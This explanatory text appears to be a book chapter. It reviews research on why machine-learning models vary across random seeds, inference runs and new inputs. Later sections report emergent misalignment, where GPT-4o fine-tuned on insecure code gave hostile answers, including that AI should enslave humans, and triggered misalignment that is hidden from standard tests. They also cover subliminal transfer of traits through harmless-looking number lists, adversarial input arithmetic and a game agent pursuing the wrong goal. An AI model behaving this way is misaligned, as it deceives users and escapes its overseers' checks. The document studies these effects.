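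The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image-recognition network, on ImageNet. The copies averaged 75.9 per cent on the ordinary test, with a standard deviation of 0.1 points. On heavily pixelated versions of the same images, the average fell to 19.7 per cent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Changing the brightness instead produced a standard deviation of only 0.3 points, so the seed mattered much more for some disturbances than for others. A copy's score on the ordinary test was almost no use for predicting its score on the corrupted images. A larger network, which other researchers had pre-trained on a much bigger image collection, was more accurate throughout but showed the same pattern. The standard deviation across its copies was 0.1 points on the ordinary test and 1.9 points on images with altered contrast.

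Models with equal scores also disagreed about individual pictures. Two copies of ResNet-50 gave different answers on 16 per cent of ordinary ImageNet pictures. They disagreed on 51 per cent of ObjectNet, a set of photographs of everyday objects in varied settings and positions. Some of the increase comes from the choice of objects, since the copies disagreed on 25 per cent of the ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object.

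The medical results are smaller and more mixed. Ten copies of a model that detects diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina differed only in the starting values for the last stage of training. Their scores varied more on images from a camera type absent from the training data than on the standard test, and the smaller number of images was unlikely to explain all of the difference (p = 0.007). Two of the copies gave almost equally reliable probabilities for the four familiar camera types, but their reliability differed markedly for the new type. A clinic with the new type of camera would have received different risk estimates depending on which copy it used.

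D'Amour and colleagues compared the accuracy of ten copies of a skin-condition model across skin types. The variation among copies clearly exceeded sampling noise for only one of the four types they examined (p = 0.03). Four such tests would produce at least one result that strong by chance about one time in nine, and the researchers describe the finding as exploratory.

Language models gave a clearer result. The researchers pre-trained BERT, a language model with 340 million parameters, five times and then trained each copy 20 times to judge how similar two sentences are. All 100 models agreed well with human judges, with correlations between 0.87 and 0.90. But they differed widely in how strongly they linked occupations with gender. The correlation between a model's associations and the actual share of women in each occupation ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, and a developer could not have told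 from the ordinary test score where in that range her model fell.

### Shortcuts that the data reward

A *shortcut* is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has little to do with what the model is for, like the snow behind the bears. The seed determines whether the braking model uses one. Other shortcuts predict the label so consistently in the training data that nearly every run will learn them.

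D'Amour and colleagues describe a skin-cancer network that relied heavily on surgical ink, which doctors had drawn around lesions they judged cancerous. The doctors may have known things that the photograph does not show, such as the patient's history. In that case the ink contains real information about the label, and a model has to use it to reach the lowest possible loss. In a clinic where the network sees the lesion before any doctor has marked it, the network loses one of its best clues.

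Retraining a model with different random seeds can distinguish these two failures. The copies should share the defect if the shortcut improves accuracy on the training data, and should differ if other solutions fit the data equally well. Engineers can repair the braking model without losing accuracy on the ordinary test, since (1, 0) already scores 100 per cent. But making the skin-cancer network ignore ink will lower its score on held-out photographs that contain ink, so a team that selects models by that score would reject the repaired network even though it is better.

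If a shortcut is slightly more predictive than the intended feature, or easier for gradient descent to find, models trained from most random seeds will learn the shortcut, but a few will not.

### Seed effects in recent models

Researchers have kept measuring the effect of seeds, and their results appear to conflict. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a project that compared recipes for fine-tuning, which means further training of an existing model. The researchers retrained with the same recipe and data, changing only the seed. On a 1,000-question test, the chance selection of questions can shift a score by about ±3.4 percentage points. The variation between training runs was roughly twice as large, and the researchers had been ranking recipes by differences smaller than that.

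Medical imaging has a similar difficulty. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, collected seed effects from earlier studies and found standard deviations from 0.002 to 0.024 on scales that run from 0 to 1. They then added the seed to the usual formula for the uncertainty in a comparison of two models A and B:

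SE² = SE²(test) + δ²(A) + δ²(B)

A bigger test set shrinks only the first term. If the seed shifts each model's score by 1 point (δ = 0.01), even an infinitely large test would leave a standard error of 1.4 points, and one model would have to lead by about 2.3 points for us to be 95 per cent sure that its method is better. In their simulations with realistic test sets, the necessary lead was above 3 points. The seed effects were measured in studies with fewer than 200 test cases, and Sanchez and colleagues expect the overall variation to be smaller on larger tests.

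Several other teams found hardly any effect. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports average benchmark scores of 54.3, 54.0 and 54.5 for a language model with 3 billion parameters trained from three seeds. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) measured how much the loss of models with 300 million parameters varied between runs. The standard deviation was 0.0076 when only the starting parameters changed, 0.0072 when only the order of the data changed, and 0.0082 when both changed. If the two effects were independent, their variances would add, and changing both would give about 0.0105. Each estimate comes from only five runs, but it seems that a small disturbance of either kind is enough to change the course of training, and a second one adds little.

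Most of the contradiction comes from differences in what each team measured. Loss and broad averages combine many predictions, so the differences between runs mostly cancel out. Narrower measurements vary more. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) tested models fine-tuned with three seeds for human-like cognitive biases. Some biases were nearly absent with one seed and strong with another, although scores on a broad knowledge test varied only slightly less. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) found that most results on specific points of grammar were stable across three seeds, and that the less stable results tended to be on points the models had not learned well.

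Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the next-token probabilities of models trained with different random seeds. The models started by spreading probability almost evenly, quickly became more alike, and then quickly diverged. The larger models then slowly converged again, and did so faster the larger they were, but the smaller ones never did. The models agreed most on frequent words and on function words such as "the" and "of", and less on rare words and on the content words that carry most of a sentence's meaning. Size seems to make training runs more consistent, but *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026), whose appendix reviews this work, mentions occasional outlier runs among language models that otherwise trained much alike.

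### Smooth loss and sudden scores

The loss of a language model is predictable in another way too. As developers add parameters, data and computing power, it falls along a smooth curve called a *scaling law*. A common form for the effect of the number of parameters N is

L(N) = L∞ + (c/N)^α

where L∞ is the loss that no increase in size would remove, and c and α are constants fitted to small models. If α is 0.1, a tenfold increase in size cuts the part above L∞ by about 21 per cent, whatever the starting size. Developers can therefore train a few small models and estimate the loss of a large one before they pay for it.

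A model's loss can fall smoothly even if the model acquires each skill suddenly, as long as it acquires different skills at different times. Suppose that predicting text draws on a thousand separate skills, each of which lowers the loss by 0.001. Acquiring one of them suddenly would lower the loss by only an eighth of the standard deviation between seeds in *Pre-training under infinite compute*.

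In 2022 Wei and colleagues described "emergent abilities", which are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones. On some benchmarks, scores stayed near zero through several increases in size and then rose steeply. On this view, a model must reach a certain size before it can learn certain things, and extrapolating from smaller models does not predict these abilities.

Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the jumps came largely from the choice of metric. Suppose the answer to a test question is a ten-digit number, and a model gets credit only if every digit is right. If it gets each digit right with probability *p*, independently of the others, its expected score is *p*¹⁰. As *p* rises from 0.5 to 0.7, 0.9 and 0.98, the score rises from 0.1 per cent to 3, 35 and 82 per cent. All-or-nothing marking therefore makes a steady improvement in digit accuracy look like a sudden jump.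 Many such jumps become smooth curves under a metric that gives partial credit, or one based on the probability of the correct answer.

This reply was right about a large share of the reported cases, but not all of them. Schaeffer and colleagues themselves found that performance on some tasks still jumped under smoother metrics.

### One size, two outcomes

Most scaling curves show a single training run at each model size, so they can't show how much of a jump is due to luck. For *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers from hundreds of random seeds. In one experiment, they trained the networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, some seeds produced networks that could handle the longer numbers, others produced networks that mostly failed, and few fell in between.

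As the networks grew, the proportion of successful seeds rose gradually, but a single run at each size can still show a sudden jump. If 30 per cent of runs succeed at one size and 60 per cent at the next, a researcher who trains one model of each size has a 42 per cent chance of seeing a failure followed by a success. She might report that the ability emerges at the larger size, although 30 per cent of models at the smaller size would have had it. With other seeds, the same experiment can give a smooth curve or even a decline.

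The runs still fell into two groups when Zhao and colleagues replaced accuracy with a continuous measure, the loss on the worst-predicted token of each answer, so all-or-nothing marking did not cause the split. This counts against the view that a better metric always makes the jump disappear. Their results also weaken the idea that a model gains the ability by reaching some large size. Networks with too few layers never succeeded, but the minimum size was well below the size at which most runs succeeded.

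To get closer to real language models, the researchers took Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, replaced the weights in the last attention layer and the output layer with random numbers, and trained the models again on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. They did this 80 times for each mixture. When exam questions made up 5 per cent of the data, most of the smaller models scored near zero. At 10 per cent, some scored near zero and the others scored 25 per cent or above. When the share of exam questions exceeded 20 per cent, all of the smaller models scored roughly 25 per cent or more. The larger model reliably reached that score with exam questions making up only 10 per cent of the data.

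Guessing among four options scores 25 per cent, so the split mostly concerns whether a model had learned to answer with one of the options at all. That is a modest ability, and randomising the last layers only approximates training a model from scratch, though it takes less compute. Even so, across the same 80 runs the ordinary training loss formed a single smooth hump, while the loss on the exam questions formed separate clusters. The training loss alone would not have shown which models could take the exam.

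A grammar experiment by Zhao and colleagues gives another example of two cues that always agree. They trained small networks to turn statements into questions. For "the driver can leave", moving the first auxiliary verb to the front and moving the main clause's auxiliary both give "can the driver leave?". The two rules give different results for "the driver who has slept can leave", where the first produces "has the driver who slept can leave?". All the question examples in training fitted both rules, though other sentences in the data favoured one or the other.

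When networks had six layers and 90 per cent of those other sentences favoured the correct rule, most seeds produced networks that scored 100 per cent on the revealing sentences, but some produced networks that scored 0. Three-layer networks mostly scored around 70 per cent, apparently because they were too small to apply either rule consistently. Greater size made the networks more consistent, but some still followed the wrong rule.

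### Attention patterns that arrive late

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examines when an ability appears within a single training run. The study used checkpoints, copies saved throughout training, from the Pythia family of language models. It covered five model sizes from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each.

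One task was to continue a repeated sequence. The model received the digits 1 to 9 followed by 1 to 8, and had to predict 9. At the smaller sizes, models trained from some seeds never learned this. At 160 and 410 million parameters, the models from all ten seeds learned it, but at different points in training. Larger models learned it earlier on average. In the plotted run, the probability of the correct digit stayed very low and then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next.

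At that point, the model's *attention* changed. Attention is the part of a transformer that controls how strongly each position in the text draws on earlier positions, and it is divided into many heads, each with its own pattern. Before the jump, the relevant heads spread their attention almost evenly. Afterwards, some heads linked each digit to the one before it, and others linked the current digit to the one that had followed it earlier in the sequence. Together, these two kinds of head are enough to copy a repetition.

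The researchers tested whether the new patterns caused the improvement. They took the last checkpoint that still failed and gave it the attention patterns of 16 heads from the next checkpoint, leaving all its other parameters unchanged. It then gained most of the missing ability. They had chosen the heads by their effect on the same prompt, which makes a positive result more likely, but the intervention is still much stronger evidence than a coincidence in timing. They found the same connection in three other tasks, including one that requires working out which of two people a sentence refers to.

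An artificial task suggests why such patterns appear suddenly. Baherwani and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to compute 16 output bits, each of which depends on whether the number of 1s among three particular input bits is odd or even. If the inputs are random, knowing two of the three bits does not help predict the output. A head that has found two of the right positions therefore barely reduces the loss, which stays flat until the head finds all three. When the researchers added a bias that directed attention to the right positions, the network learned the task smoothly and almost at once.

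These models had at most 410 million parameters, about a thousandth of the 405 billion in Meta's largest Llama 3.1 language model, released in 2024. Nobody has published a comparable set of runs with different seeds at that scale, because each run is so expensive. Larger models reliably acquire simple abilities like repetition, but Zhao and colleagues found outcomes most divided for abilities near the limit of what a given model can learn. It is not known whether the largest models also split by seed on their hardest tasks, and a developer who trains such a model only once cannot find out.

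### Forecasting the total

Broad capability has improved much more steadily than these single abilities. The research institute Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In its September 2026 data, the best score has risen along a straight line by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models (models that work through a problem in text before they answer). Thirteen models set a new record in that period, and all scored within about 2.2 points of that line.

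Part of that regularity comes from averaging over benchmarks, which hides jumps in any one of them. Epoch AI also fitted the line to those same thirteen points, so we should expect a close fit. Its forecast is less exact. If a model sets a new record at the end of 2026, the institute is 90 per cent confident that the score will be between 166 and 176, a range equal to more than eight months of progress.

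The slope has changed once already. Earlier models improved by 6 points a year, and extending that trend to June 2026 gives a score of about 144. The record that month was 162, nearly three years ahead of the trend, even though the trend had been steady for as long as anyone had measured it.

Forecasts of the total loss are still the best available. The newsletter writer Zvi reports in *AI #196* that in November 2026 OpenAI published how its models' perplexity, a number computed directly from the loss, had improved over time, and proposed it as a measure for pacing AI development. A regulator could use such a figure to judge how fast the field is moving. It would help little in predicting whether the next model can, say, find a particular kind of security flaw, because such an ability may barely affect the loss.

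### One finished model, several answers

Seeds explain why two training runs produce different models, but not why a finished chatbot, with every parameter fixed, may give different answers to the same question.

The main reason is the randomness that designers add on purpose. The program around a language model turns the model's score *z* for each possible next token into a probability and draws one token:

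P(token *i*) ∝ e^(*zᵢ*/T)

The number T is the *temperature*. If "yes" has a probability of 0.7 and "no" has 0.3 at T = 1, they have 0.84 and 0.16 at T = 0.5. As T approaches zero, the probability of the most likely token approaches 1. Developers keep some randomness because it makes the text more varied. They can remove it by always taking the most likely token, or make it repeatable by fixing the random seed.

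Even at a temperature of zero, commercial chatbots can give different answers to the same prompt. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces this remaining variation to rounding. A computer keeps a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the result. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two 0.4s first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

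The order of additions varies because a server processes requests from many users together in a *batch*, and the number of requests affects how the software divides up its long sums. The same question can therefore go through its additions in a different order at a busy moment than at a quiet one. Many engineers had assumed that the order varies because graphics chips do thousands of calculations in parallel and the parts finish in an unpredictable sequence. But the company points out that programs for running language models almost never add numbers in order of arrival. If a chip multiplies the same two matrices a thousand times, it gets exactly the same result each time.

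The resulting differences are tiny and usually change nothing. But if two tokens are almost tied, a difference in a late decimal place can change which one is selected, and every later token depends on that selection. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that the problem is worst in reasoning models, because they generate long chains of intermediate text over which an early difference can grow, sometimes enough to change the accuracy of the final answers.

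So the model is still a fixed function, and is repeatable in the sense used earlier. The service is not repeatable, because its output depends on the server's load as well as on the question, and the user can't see or control that load.

Engineers can remove this effect too, but the model then runs more slowly. Thinking Machines Lab rewrote the three operations responsible so that they add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. A summary of its results on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, reports that one prompt produced 80 different completions before the change and only one after it. A speed test in the same summary took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes how the developers of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models, built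 the method into their software the same month.

The guarantee holds only for one combination of hardware and software. Another chip model or software version may round numbers differently, so replacing a server can change the system's answers even if its parameters stay the same.

Exact repetition is harder in training. One common routine for computing gradients in language models adds numbers in the order they arrive, which can vary, so two runs with the same seed, data and machine can diverge. Thinking Machines Lab mentions a version of the routine that avoids this but needs 40 per cent more arithmetic. A developer who uses this version can reproduce a training run exactly, but the resulting model still depends on the arbitrary choice of seed.

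## How trained models behave on cases they were not trained on

Even a developer who can reproduce a training run exactly has seen the finished model respond to only a tiny share of its possible inputs. The model's behaviour on the rest depends on how those inputs differ from the training data and on unintended connections between tasks that formed during training.

### When the data no longer match

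The National Academies trace distribution shift to gaps in the training data, to training in simulation, and to rare cases that become common.

A gap is a part of the operational design domain that the training data cover poorly. A network that learned stop signs from clear photographs will have difficulty recognizing them in fog or heavy snow. Changes to the machine can also cause difficulty. Robots that learned to grasp objects succeed far less often after someone alters the scene or the shape of the gripper.

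Developers use simulated data because some events, such as a child running into the road, are dangerous and hard to film in large numbers. But a simulator leaves things out, such as glare on a wet lens, and can add patterns that real roads don't have. If simulated pedestrians always have slightly sharper outlines than the background, a model may learn to detect them by that sharpness, which won't help it detect pedestrians on a real road.

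Models can perform badly on rare cases because training minimises the average error. Suppose a blood marker indicates a disease above a reading of 5 in most patients but above 3 in a smaller group, and the model has no input that tells the groups apart. Of 1,000 patients in the training data, 50 belong to the smaller group. A threshold of 5 misclassifies only the 20 patients in the smaller group whose readings lie between 3 and 5. A threshold of 3 would correct those 20 but might misclassify 200 of the other 950. Training therefore produces a threshold of 5, with an error rate of 2 per cent.

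In a hospital where the proportions are reversed, the same model misclassifies 38 per cent of patients. The National Academies say that error rates often rise in this way when a medical imaging system trained at a university hospital is used at a hospital with a different mix of patients, such as military veterans. A developer can calculate the new error rate in advance if she has measured the rate for each group separately, but not if she has recorded only the overall rate of 2 per cent.

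### Why unfamiliar inputs go unnoticed

A system can be designed to recognise when conditions differ from those it was trained on, but this doesn't fully solve the problem. The National Academies describe a driver-assistance system for motorways in good weather that checks its location by satellite positioning and uses a camera to check for fog. If the fog check is itself a learned model, it will sometimes be wrong too. Even within the stated conditions, the system can encounter things it wasn't trained on, such as new kinds of vehicle on a dry motorway in daylight.

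A program usually detects a new kind of object by comparing a neural network's internal representation of the object with its representations of the kinds it was trained on. If even the closest of these is far away, the program reports the object as new. This works only if the network represents the features that distinguish the object from those kinds.

Suppose a network is trained to separate cars from lorries, and height is enough to do this in every training image. The training objective does not reward the network for representing legs, fur or wheels, so its internal representation may contain little besides height. If so, the network's layers discard the obvious differences between the pixels of a horse and those of a car. When both are 1.5 m tall, they produce nearly the same internal numbers, and a program that checks those numbers for unfamiliar inputs does not flag the horse.

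The National Academies call deep networks "lazy" for this reason. Networks that learn without labels keep more information because they have to represent whatever varies in the training data, but they can still miss an object that differs in a feature that never varied in that data. Developers try to make the training data as diverse as possible, but no one can guarantee that the data include every way a future object might be new.

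### Small changes that add up

An *adversarial input* is one that somebody has altered deliberately to cause an error, whereas weather and new vehicles can cause errors only by accident. One example is the picture of a school bus that AlexNet classified as an ostrich. Simple arithmetic shows why very small alterations can be enough.

Take a model that multiplies each of 1,000 inputs by a weight and adds up the results:

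output = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*₁₀₀₀*x*₁₀₀₀

Suppose a model's output is a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, and the weights average 0.1 in size, some positive and some negative. An attacker raises each input that has a positive weight by 0.01 and lowers each input that has a negative weight by 0.01. Each change raises the output by 0.001 on average, so together they raise it by 1,000 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 1.0. Reversing every change lowers the output by 1.0 instead. If the model reports a stop sign whenever its output is above zero, and the original output was 0.6, the reversed changes lower it to −0.4 and the model no longer reports the sign.

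Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight is 0.1 in size, random changes typically move the output by about 0.03, so a model can pass a test with random noise and still be easy to attack. The two-second braking rule has only two inputs, distance and speed. Changing both by 1 per cent can change their quotient by about 2 per cent, which matters only if the car was already almost at the threshold.

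The model above is this sensitive even though it is linear, so a large number of inputs is enough to cause the sensitivity. Nolte and colleagues attribute it to the strong non-linearity of neural networks, which can amplify a small change but is not required. For a deep network, an attacker can find the most damaging direction by using backpropagation to compute the gradient with respect to the pixels instead of the parameters.

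Developers can train networks on attacked images to make them more resistant to attack. RobustBench, a public benchmark, measures *robust accuracy*, the share of images that a network still classifies correctly after an attack. In 2025 the National Academies reported that researchers had not raised robust accuracy much above 70 per cent. That figure fits the benchmark's best-known ranking, which uses small colour images in ten classes and in which the attacker can change every colour value by up to 8/255 of its range, or about 3 per cent.

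Robust accuracy applies only to the type of attack assumed in measuring it. A sticker on a road sign changes a few pixels by far more than the 3 per cent limit allows. The National Academies note that researchers have fooled vision systems with stickers in the real world.

### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Further training on a different task may change a language model's answers, even to familiar inputs.

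Betley and colleagues reported the best-known case in 2025 and published a journal version in *Nature* in January 2026. According to the publisher's summary, Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic coding tasks to write code with security flaws, which it then did more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20 per cent of a set of questions unrelated to code, compared with none before fine-tuning. When asked for philosophical thoughts, for example, it suggested that artificial intelligence should enslave humans. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*.

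*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the training examples, the user had not asked for insecure code and the assistant gave no warning. The original study also trained one set of control models on secure code and another on insecure code that the user had requested for educational purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither set showed the effect. Fine-tuning on code, even insecure code, was therefore not enough to cause it, and the apparent reason for the request made a difference.

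The 20 per cent comes from only eight questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the original researchers picked these questions because they produced interesting behaviour, and that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how widely the behaviour had spread.

The measured rate of misalignment also depends on how answers are scored. Another language model usually scores each answer, and an answer below some threshold counts as misaligned. When Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, rescored the same answers with different judges and threshold rules, the rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 per cent. They also fine-tuned a small Llama model on odd but harmless material. Of its coherent answers, 5.9 per cent counted as misaligned when it was trained on unpopular aesthetic tastes,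 and 4.5 per cent when it was trained on scatological answers. A rate of about 5 per cent therefore means little by itself, and a comparison with models trained on secure code is more informative.

### Replications in other models

Schreiber and Goldstein repeated the experiment with GPT-4o and 12 open models of up to 671 billion parameters. They compared each model trained on insecure code with a copy trained on secure code. GPT-4o showed the effect on all six tests. Only two of the open models, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, showed it with both random seeds, and three more showed it with one seed. Larger models were more susceptible (r = 0.67).

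Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear link with size. They fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception and discrimination, on prompts outside the subject of the training data. Their measure is

Δ = (*r*′ − *r*) / (1 − *r*)

where *r* is the rate of a behaviour before fine-tuning and *r*′ the rate afterwards. A rise from 20 to 60 per cent uses up half of the 80 points that were available, so Δ is 0.5. Averaged over behaviours and datasets, Δ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B.

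Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost almost 7 points on tests of general capability, so part of its score may come from general damage. Qwen3.8's behaviour hardly changed, possibly because the fine-tuning method reached only part of its unusual architecture. Each combination of model and dataset had only one seed.

The two replications conflict less than their summaries suggest. Domingues and colleagues tested no models with more than 70 billion parameters, while Schreiber and Goldstein found a consistent effect only above 200 billion. In line with that finding, the smaller models in the later study gave virtually no misaligned answers to the original eight questions after training on insecure code. After training on incorrect financial advice, 18 per cent of answers were misaligned. The eight questions also missed some changes, since training on insecure code increased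 discrimination (Δ = 0.18) even though the score on those questions was zero.

Dubiński and colleagues found a more worrying way for a test to miss the problem. They trained GPT-4o on insecure code mixed with ordinary helpful conversations, a remedy other researchers had proposed. Even when insecure code made up 90 per cent of the mixture, the model gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4 per cent of the standard questions. When the researchers asked the same questions but told the model to format its answers as Python code, the rate rose to 25 per cent. It was still 22 per cent when insecure code made up only a fifth of the mixture.

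In another experiment, a fifth of the training data consisted of fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. The model answered safely when a user complained of boredom on a road trip, but 8.7 per cent of its answers were misaligned when the user was bored on a fishing trip. The control with educational requests was weaker than it had looked, because GPT-4.1 trained on that dataset gave misaligned answers when the test prompts also mentioned an educational purpose.

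### Competing explanations

Many researchers explain emergent misalignment in terms of *personas*. A language model learns to continue text by many kinds of people, including malicious ones. Supplying insecure code without a warning is typical of a malicious person, so training can fit 6,000 such examples efficiently by strengthening the model's general tendency to write like one. That tendency also affects its answers about philosophy or money. This would explain why the educational version had no effect on the standard questions. The models' internals provide some support for this explanation. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) reports that three of the five attention heads that contributed most to misaligned answers were the same in every fine-tuned model it examined. However, those heads might contribute to many kinds of answer.

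Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona account. They rewrote training data without changing the content, turning advice into code or code into advice, and the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5 per cent on average. Format should matter less if the model is simply adopting an evil character. They also compared the directions in which different datasets moved a model's internal state. Bad medical and bad financial advice moved one model in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of 0.77 (1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated). For bad medical advice and insecure code, the figure was −0.04. This is at least evidence against a single direction of "badness" behind every case.

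Schreiber and Goldstein put more weight on the length of training. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had acquired 93 per cent of its skill at writing insecure code by step 8 of 40, before its other answers had measurably changed. In five of the seven runs that became misaligned, stopping early avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90 per cent of the skill. Early stopping is useful, but it doesn't explain why further training changes a model's answers about philosophy. It also depends on a test that can detect misalignment, which Dubiński and colleagues showed the standard questions can easily miss.

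In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced the effect but found that it depended heavily on superficial features of the data. Earlier work had suggested that a little further training on good answers quickly reverses the damage. When Rao and colleagues controlled for answer length, most of that rapid recovery disappeared.

### Traits that pass through numbers

In emergent misalignment, a reviewer could at least see that the training data contained bad code. Cloud and colleagues described a case where the data look harmless, which they called *subliminal learning* (2025, later published in *Nature*).

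Researchers instruct a language model, the "teacher", to love owls, and then have it continue lists of random numbers. They filter the output to keep only properly formatted numbers. They then fine-tune a second copy of the original model, the "student", on these lists and ask it for its favourite animal. They also train a control student on numbers from a model that received no instruction about owls. If the first student names owls more often than the control does, the preference has passed through the numbers.

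The 2025 experiments relied mainly on OpenAI models that outsiders can no longer fine-tune, so van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026) repeated the test on open-weight models in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*. They used 10,000 number lists per teacher and five seeds. Preferences for several animals passed to students based on Qwen2.5-7B, and preferences for politicians passed more strongly. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06 per cent of its answers, compared with about 78 per cent for the student whose teacher preferred him.

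Preferences did not transfer consistently, though. Qwen students whose teachers favoured elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Lists of chess moves transmitted preferences more weakly than numbers, and the Ministral model showed almost no effect with either. Single-digit numbers produced a stronger effect than three-digit numbers, although the researchers had expected shorter numbers to weaken it by carrying less information.

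Inspecting the data would have helped little. A simple classifier scored 0.53 at separating the lists of a teacher model with a preference for pandas from ordinary lists, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The lists still differ statistically. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) describes an experiment on small models where artificial lists, drawn at random according to the teacher's number frequencies, preserved 40 to 92 per cent of the effect. A bias too faint to detect in one list can apparently add up over thousands of examples.

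### How numbers can carry a preference

A model with one shared parameter *s* shows the principle. Suppose its score for writing the digit 7 is 2*s* and its score for naming owls is 3*s*. The instruction to love owls has the same effect as raising *s* by 0.1, so the teacher's score for 7 rises by 0.2. A student that starts from the same model and learns to write 7 as often as the teacher does also raises *s* by 0.1, so its score for owls rises by 0.3. In a model with a different history, a separate parameter might control owls, and copying the digits would not change the owl score.

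*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in real models. A *steering vector* is a fixed list of numbers added to a model's internal state to change its behaviour. The researchers calculated the average change that the animal instruction made to the teacher's internal state, and found that fine-tuning had moved the student's state in much the same direction. When they removed the component in that direction from the teacher's state while it wrote numbers, the students acquired almost none of the preference. When they undid the corresponding change in a student after fine-tuning, more than half of the preference disappeared, so most of the effect, though perhaps not all, comes from this one direction.

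Their account also explains why transfer between different models usually fails, because the same direction has different effects on the numbers each model writes. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites a possible exception, a study in which ordinary prose carried a trait between models with different architectures. The paper's own experiments passed a trait down a chain of student models, each trained on the output of the one before. If the trait reached the first student, it faded only slowly along the chain.

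The most important limit is that the effect may depend on the method of fine-tuning. Most of these experiments used LoRA, which freezes the model's original parameters and trains a small set of added ones. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect was strongest when the added set was of medium size and disappeared when the researchers trained all the parameters. Blank and colleagues also saw preferences pass only with LoRA. The effect also depended on the introductory instruction used in training. One student named wolves in 50 per cent of its answers when the test included that instruction, and in 13 per cent when it did not. These findings make accidental transmission less likely in ordinary use, but LoRA is a common method, and OpenAI has not said how its fine-tuning service works.

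### What developers could have foreseen

Developers knew in 2023 that fine-tuning can weaken a model's safety training. Domingues and colleagues cite work from that year in which fine-tuning on even harmless data made models less likely to refuse dangerous requests. A careful developer who trained a model on insecure code would therefore have tested its refusals again, but would have had little reason to ask it about philosophy. Li and colleagues describe the original discovery as an accident.

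Now that researchers know what to look for, they can predict some of the pattern before training. Li and colleagues ran a model on the prompts of a harmful dataset before fine-tuning, averaged its internal states, and measured how far each of 822 test prompts lay from that average. After fine-tuning, the prompts closest to the average tended to get the worst answers, with a mean rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. However, the researchers averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts, which removes much of the variation between individual answers. They also reported the layer of each model that gave the best result.

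The forecast also identifies only which prompts are most at risk once the developer has chosen a dataset. She would first want to know whether the dataset is dangerous at all. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) tested a different score for this, also calculated on the model before fine-tuning. The score failed to rank the two datasets that caused the most misalignment above the harmless educational one.

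Subliminal learning is similar. Blank and colleagues could predict fairly well which of 16 animal preferences would transfer (ρ = 0.75) by adding each animal's steering vector to the original model and checking whether its answers changed. The vectors for raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had no effect, and those preferences did not transfer. But this test requires the developer to know which trait the teacher has, and she may not. The student may also acquire a different trait. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a student's preference for a related trait can increase more than its preference for the teacher's trait.

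Developers can expect training on one task to affect others, because the same parameters serve them all. But as of 2026, they still have to rely mostly on testing to find out which answers change and in which models.

### Competence with the wrong target

A model in an unfamiliar setting may also keep its skills but use them for the wrong purpose. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralisation*. In a 2022 experiment, Langosco and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train an agent to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put it elsewhere, the agent still avoided the obstacles expertly, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level.

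Getting the coin and getting to the right-hand end had earned the same reward in every training level, so the reward gave no basis for separating the two goals, just as the driving records gave no basis for separating closeness from brake lights. The racing drones flew less skilfully when the track was altered, and they lost to human champions. The CoinRun agent kept its skill but pursued the wrong goal, so an observer who watched only how well it moved would have seen nothing wrong.

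### How much the open world explains

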